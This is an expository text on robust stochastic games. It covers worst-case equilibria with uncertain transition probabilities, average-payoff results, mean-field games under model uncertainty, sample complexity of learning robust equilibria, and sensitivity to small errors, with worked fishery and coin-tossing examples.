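A zero-sum game usually stops being zero-sum when both players judge by the worst case, because the worst-case model differs between them. In an example from Roch and Wang, with one number filled in, two players each choose 1 or 2. If their choices differ, neither player ever gets anything. If their choices match, player 2 may have to pay player 1 one unit per round forever. This is certain for one of the two numbers and has probability 0.2 for the other, but the players don't know which is which. Both care about their average payoff per round.

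If player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 always chooses 1, player 1 is guaranteed only 0.1 per round, while player 2 could lose as much as 0.5. These worst cases do not add up to zero, so the standard theory of zero-sum games no longer applies.

Roch and Wang use this game to show that an equilibrium in stationary policies may not exist. But their calculation gives player 2 minus player 1's worst-case payoff, which is player 2's best case. This makes player 2 an optimist, and the equilibrium disappears as it did in matching pennies with an optimist. If each player considers his own worst case, as their general definition requires, the game has an equilibrium in which both toss a fair coin and player 1 wins 0.3 per round on average in either model. Tossing a coin protects against the uncertainty here because the probabilities for different actions are linked. Under (s, a)-rectangularity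 it would give no protection, because nature would in effect choose the transition probabilities after the coins had landed.

Long-run average payoffs, however, require extra assumptions. With such payoffs, the Big Match has no equilibrium in stationary policies even when the transition probabilities are known.

### Average payoffs

Roch and Wang prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists for average payoffs if U is (s, a)-rectangular, closed and convex, and the game is irreducible. In an irreducible game, play keeps returning to every state, whatever policies the players use and whichever P in U is true. The fishery game is not irreducible, because a lost stock never returns.

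Suppose instead that a lost stock recovers with probability 0.1 per round, and that a healthy one disappears with probability 0.01 even if both firms fish lightly. Heavy fishing adds p for each firm, as before. The Bellman equation becomes

g + h(s) = maxₓ Σₐ x(aᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) [rᵢ(s, a) + min Σ p(s′)h(s′)],

where g is the player's guaranteed average payoff and h(s) measures how good it is to start in state s. If both firms fish lightly, g is 1.82, and h is 18.2 higher for a healthy stock than for a lost one. Heavy fishing for one round earns a firm 1 more, but at p = 0.2 it costs 0.2 × 18.2 = 3.6 in expected future payoffs, so light fishing is still the worst-case equilibrium.

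Without discounting, the earlier proof of uniqueness fails, and adding the same constant to every h(s) in a solution gives another solution. Roch and Wang prove that in irreducible games any two solutions differ only by such a constant, both for the best-policy equation and for the corresponding equation for any fixed policy. They also report that a previously published proof that such equations have solutions was wrong.

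Uncertain transitions also require a new argument that the best-reply set is convex. When transitions are known, one can use the long-run frequencies of states and actions, which form a convex set. The corresponding set need not be convex when transitions are uncertain, and the worst model for a mixture of two optimal policies may differ from the worst model for either policy.

Their argument starts from a solution (g, h) of the equation for the best policy. An optimal policy uses only actions that attain the maximum in each state, because a worse action would lose something each time the game returned to that state. So the same g and h also solve the fixed-policy equation of every optimal policy. With h held fixed, that equation is linear in the policy, because nature's minimum is taken separately for each action. Averaging the equations of two optimal policies therefore gives the equation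 of their mixture, with the same g. By uniqueness, the mixture guarantees g, so it is optimal too.

Roch and Wang extend the result to *weakly communicating* games. In these games, each player can get from any state to any other by some policy of his own, whatever the others do, except for states that the game eventually leaves for good under all policies. The fishery with permanent loss fails this condition too. The optimal h must also be unique up to a constant. The fixed-policy equation may have no solution in these games, so the proof uses only those best replies that maximise the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in every state. A fixed point among these replies is enough for an equilibrium.

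In irreducible games, any limit of discounted robust equilibria as the discount factor γ approaches 1 is an equilibrium for average payoffs. The average-payoff problem is harder, but analysts can approximate its solution by solving a discounted game with γ close to 1.

### Very large populations

Tracking every player is impractical in a game with thousands of similar players, so a mean-field game replaces the other players with the share of the population in each state. These shares follow a predictable path if the transition probabilities are known. When the probabilities are uncertain, we have to decide whether the worst-case probabilities for one player also apply to everyone else.

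In *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study games in which players see the population's current shares and can respond to them. They prove that a worst-case equilibrium exists for any finite number of identical players if payoffs and uncertainty sets vary continuously and the sets are closed and convex. Testing one-round deviations is enough to check a candidate equilibrium. If none of them gains more than ε, longer deviations gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at γ = 0.9.

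Langner and colleagues give an alternative definition in which each player takes a forecast of the population's path as given, and nature chooses the worst transition probabilities for that player alone. In equilibrium, the forecast must come true under those probabilities.

Liang and colleagues give an example in which the two definitions disagree. Initially, 30% of the population is in state 2, which nobody leaves. A player in state 1 chooses an effort u between 0 and 1 and immediately receives 0.3u − u²/2. He then moves to state 2 with a probability that may differ from u by up to 0.2, and similar efforts must lead to similar probabilities. If he stays in state 1, he gets a bonus of m²/2, discounted by 0.9, where m is the share of the population in state 2 after the move.

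Under the forecast definition, a player's worst case is that he moves and misses the bonus. In equilibrium, everyone in state 1 chooses an effort of 0.162 and expects m to be 0.55, which makes the bonus 0.153. Under the other definition, nature's choice applies to everyone, and the worst case at this effort is that nobody moves, which leaves m at 0.3 and the bonus at only 0.045. Because a player who moves now misses a smaller bonus, he prefers to raise his effort to 0.26, which increases his guaranteed payoff from 0.0760 to 0.0807, so the forecast equilibrium is not an equilibrium under this definition.

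Liang and colleagues also object that a strategy based on a forecast doesn't specify what players should do if the population departs from the forecast. Their own definition avoids this problem, but it is still not known whether an equilibrium under that definition always exists in the mean-field limit. A player's best reply may jump as the population's shares change, so the fixed-point argument for finitely many players does not carry over. If the finite-player equilibria converge to a strategy that varies continuously with the shares, that strategy is a mean-field equilibrium.

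Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*, proves that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, using a definition closer to the forecast one. The definition requires the population's shares to stay constant under the worst-case transition probabilities, so the theorem describes a population in which the worst case actually occurs. Wang also finds that such an equilibrium approximates a game with many players only under an additional stability assumption, which ordinary mean-field games do not need.

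### Learning an equilibrium from data

So far the players have known U. In practice, they may have to estimate the nominal model from samples and then allow for some error around it. Recent papers study how many samples are enough to find an approximate equilibrium.

Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, compare such results for games with S states and H rounds. With a simulator that can start from any state, one algorithm for (s, a)-rectangular sets needs a number of samples proportional to

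S H³ A₁A₂⋯Aₙ / ε²,

apart from smaller factors, where Aᵢ is the number of player i's actions and ε is the permitted error. With ten players and five actions each, the product of the Aᵢ is almost 10 million. Another algorithm replaces the product with the sum, which is only 50, but needs H⁶/ε⁴ instead of H³/ε². Halving the error then takes 16 times as many samples instead of four. Gai and Shi's own algorithm needs about H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples, where d is the number of features that describe a player's state and action. It can therefore handle infinitely many states.

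These smaller sample counts are for a problem that differs in two ways. Gai and Shi look for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players must decide whether to follow a mediator before they hear any recommendation. Even in ordinary Markov games, the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. They also use a different kind of uncertainty set, in which nature responds to the average effect of the other players' policies instead of to each combination of actions. Their result therefore does not show that robust Nash equilibria are easy to learn.

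Learning is harder when players have no simulator and can learn only by playing the nominal game. Zheng and Lin (2025) study this case in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*. The worst-case model may lead to states that never occur in the nominal game, so the players cannot learn how to behave there. Zheng and Lin construct two-player games in which, whatever algorithm the players use, their total shortfall from their worst-case best replies grows in proportion to the number of games played.

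They avoid this problem by assuming that the worst state has a value of zero for every player under all policies. The original fishery meets this condition, since a lost stock is worth nothing to either firm. The worst model then only changes the probabilities of states that the players already encounter. Under this assumption, their algorithm's total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of games, so playing 100 times as many games cuts the average shortfall to about a tenth. This result is also for coarse correlated equilibria.

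### Small errors and patient players

Estimates of transition probabilities always contain some error, and even tiny errors can matter if the players are patient. Suppose the firms in the original fishery believe that light fishing never destroys the stock, but it has a 0.1% chance of doing so each round. This risk lowers the value of light fishing from 20 to 19.8 at γ = 0.9, but from 20,000 to about 1,800 at γ = 0.9999. Neyman's theorems on robust equilibria cover small errors in the players' valuations of the future, but not in the transitions. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* ends with an open problem about robustness to imprecise transition probabilities.
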